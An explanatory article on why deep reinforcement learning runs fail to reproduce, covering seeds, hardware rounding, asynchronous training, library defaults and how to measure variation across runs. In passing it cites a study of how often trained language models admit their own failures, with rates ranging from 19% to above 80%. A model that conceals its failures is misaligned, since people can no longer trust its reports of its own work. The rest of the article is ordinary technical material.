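Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated an experiment with the same code and seeds. Eight simulated four-legged robots learned to walk through narrow corridors without colliding. The experiment consisted of 832 training runs of 300 episodes, each with its own combination of settings and seed. The computing cluster contained several types of processor and distributed the runs differently the second time. The results were bitwise identical for 389 runs and differed for the other 443.

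To find the cause, Malomgré and Simoens ran one cell twice on each of two processor types, Rome and Turin. Both runs on Rome ended with 1.604167 collisions per robot, and both runs on Turin ended with 2.000000, about 25% more. The robots learned independently in a shared space, so a slight difference in one robot's step could change what all the others experienced. The test covers only one cell, but it makes processor type the likely explanation for the other mismatches too.

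Averages over eight seeds differed by about 4% between the two experiments, which is small compared with the paper's main effect, a drop from 1.90 to 0.27 collisions per robot. A 4% difference matters more when two methods have similar scores. At the same collision rate, the paper's method scored 3.83 for task throughput and a rival method scored 3.63, a lead of less than 6%.

### What a seed fixes

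A seed is the starting number for a pseudo-random generator, a formula that always produces the same sequence of random-looking numbers from the same seed. Programs use these numbers to set the network's initial weights, choose exploratory actions and shuffle data. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to operate graphical interfaces, the seed controlled which 8,000 problems the model saw, their order, and the random choice of tokens. The initial weights came from a file, so they were the same for every seed.

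A seed makes a training run repeatable only if the program passes it to every random number generator it uses. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports that its training program accepted a seed but never passed it to Python, NumPy, PyTorch, the GPU software or the simulated environments. The three runs labelled 1, 2 and 3 were therefore independent, as intended, but nobody can repeat any of them exactly.

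A complete set of seeds doesn't determine the order in which a processor adds numbers, when parallel programs finish their work, or which defaults a library uses. The same seed also doesn't produce the same run in two libraries, because they may draw random numbers in a different order. When everything else is fixed, seeding can make training exactly repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to hover, and five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. With different seeds, the standard deviation of the final return was 7% of the mean.

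### Separating the sources of randomness

In 2018, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation in scores in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout and gave each source its own seeded generator, so they could vary one source while holding the rest fixed. Each row of the table covers five runs, and the last column is the standard deviation as a share of the average score.

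| What varied between runs | Average final score | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Choice of stored experience for each update | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| The game's response to actions | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

The GPU row best isolates the effect of rounding. Some GPU operations used in training add numbers in whatever order parallel calculations finish, so they can round differently even when repeated on the same machine. The five runs began with the same weights and the same exploratory actions. Rounding took tens of thousands of steps to change an action, but by the end of training the runs' scores differed considerably.

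Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the ranking of the sources is uncertain. The score in the fifth row is low because it comes from a harder version of the game, which sometimes repeats the previous action instead of using the chosen one.

Nagarajan and colleagues also ran their deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Repeated runs on the same machine gave identical results, but the learning curves differed between the two machines.

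### When the speed of the hardware changes the result

Large training systems often split the work between actors, which run the policy to collect data, and a learner, which updates it. In a design called IMPALA, the actors and learner work at their own pace. If the learner finishes an update while an actor is partway through a rollout, the actor continues with the new policy. The data therefore depend on how fast each part runs, which a random seed doesn't control.

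Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Cleanba* by making the learner wait one second after every update. The policy changed 12 or 13 times during a 240-step rollout without the delay, and about once with it. The learning curves, based on ten seeds, differed noticeably even though every algorithm setting was the same. The researchers chose long rollouts and frequent updates to magnify the problem and tested only one game, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

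Cleanba's remedy is a fixed schedule. While the actors collect data with one version of the policy, the learner trains on the data from the version before, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. A slow computer takes longer to train but uses the same sequence of policies and data. Across Atari games, Cleanba's learning curves with one GPU and with eight were more alike than those of moolib, an asynchronous system. Even with this waiting, Cleanba's version of IMPALA ran 1.2 times as fast as moolib's on one GPU.

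### One algorithm in five libraries

Researchers often compare a new method with an existing algorithm taken from whichever library is convenient. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) identifies 23 papers that treat different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. It tests this assumption by training PPO with five libraries on 56 Atari games, using the same settings and five runs per game.

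Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example, so its share partly reflects the quality of its documentation. The RLlib result remained unexplained.

The three better libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold produce about three false positives on average. At least four of the nine are too large to explain that way.

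One cause was the maximum length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped a game after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while Baselines allowed more. With its longer limit, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points in Atlantis, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 million for the other two. With the 108,000-frame limit, it averaged 0.85 million. The change also removed the significant differences in Double Dunk and Tennis. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more discrepancies, in how time limits were handled and in a step called value clipping, that might explain the differences in the other six games.

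The choice of library can also affect a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues used Stable Baselines3's version of the DDPG algorithm to repeat three experiments from a 2017 study, which had found a best network size, reward scale and batch size. The same batch size was still best, but a smaller network did as well as the one preferred earlier, and the reward scale made no clear difference. They describe these last two results as flipped, but with five runs per setting, it is safer to say that the earlier advantages didn't reappear.

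### How widely runs vary

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. About 30% of the PPO runs failed on a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright.

The usual statistics can hide such failures. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 193 to 927. That range excludes every failed run, and no run scored near the mean. A confidence interval is even less suitable because it describes uncertainty about the mean. With four times as many runs, it would be about half as wide, even though the runs would vary as much as before.

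Tanaka and Mahmood instead report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the task's full range of scores:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum − minimum)

In the pendulum example, the spread is 80% if scores can range from 0 to 1,000. Over 21 tasks that every algorithm could partly learn, the spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The last two algorithms learn to predict the consequences of their actions. In comparable tests of ordinary image classifiers, the spread never exceeded 5%.

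With only five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are close to the worst and best results. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that this limits the measure's accuracy when each run is expensive, as with language models.

### Exact repetition or many runs

Developers can eliminate this variation by making training deterministic, which is most useful for finding causes. If repeated runs are identical, any difference that appears after a change must come from that change. Feng and colleagues could attribute the different admission rates to the group size only because their repeated runs matched exactly.

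verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* says determinism typically reduces training throughput by 10–30% for language models, and by more if a second model calculates the reward. It recommends the setting only for debugging, regression tests and research. The setting doesn't support agents that act over several turns.

A program can also seem deterministic when it isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a seed-setting function that tells PyTorch to use deterministic operations where they exist and only issue a warning where they don't. According to PyTorch's documentation, the fast versions of attention issue one warning under this setting and then run their non-deterministic code. The textbook does mention that its function may not cover every operation.

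Getting identical results on different hardware requires specially written arithmetic. *CertiSum* used its order-independent sums to train Qwen3-8B-Base on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and all the weights were bitwise identical after 200 steps. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a program that can check any step of a language model's training on several kinds of processor. Both trained models to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning would also require identical sampling and, for robots, identical physics.

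A deterministic program can reproduce an unrepresentative result exactly, which is the main objection to relying on determinism. Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program scored 146.7 in all five runs. When only the GPU's rounding varied, the average was 126.5, so the repeatable score was fairly lucky. Similarly, a team that trained Feng and colleagues' model with one answer per group could keep repeating the run and always find that the model admitted 19% of its failures. The team would not learn from these repeats that other group sizes gave rates above 80%.

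The alternative is to train many times and report the distribution of results. If 30% of runs fail, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, five runs have a 17% chance, and 20 runs have less than a 0.1% chance. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), repeated runs are the common practice in machine learning, partly because full determinism can require so many resources.

Repeated runs are expensive too, especially when the effect under study is small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that it would need about 11 runs per method to confirm a difference of 6.3 percentage points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Many language-model studies can't afford that many runs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), for example, ran each training configuration once and warns that its confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

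Developers can combine the approaches by making each run deterministic and using several seeds. They can then measure the spread across seeds, and anyone with the same hardware and software can repeat an unusual run to investigate it. Running several seeds on one machine can also give some idea of the results on other hardware. In Feng and colleagues' study, changing the seed and changing the group size produced similarly wide ranges of admission rates. But more seeds won't expose a library's unusual default, such as a longer episode limit, because the default affects every run in the same way.

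Whether repeated training runs appear to match also depends on what developers measure. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports average mathematics scores of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 for three GRPO runs. These are good evidence that the score is repeatable, but they don't show whether the three models respond to their own mistakes in the same way.
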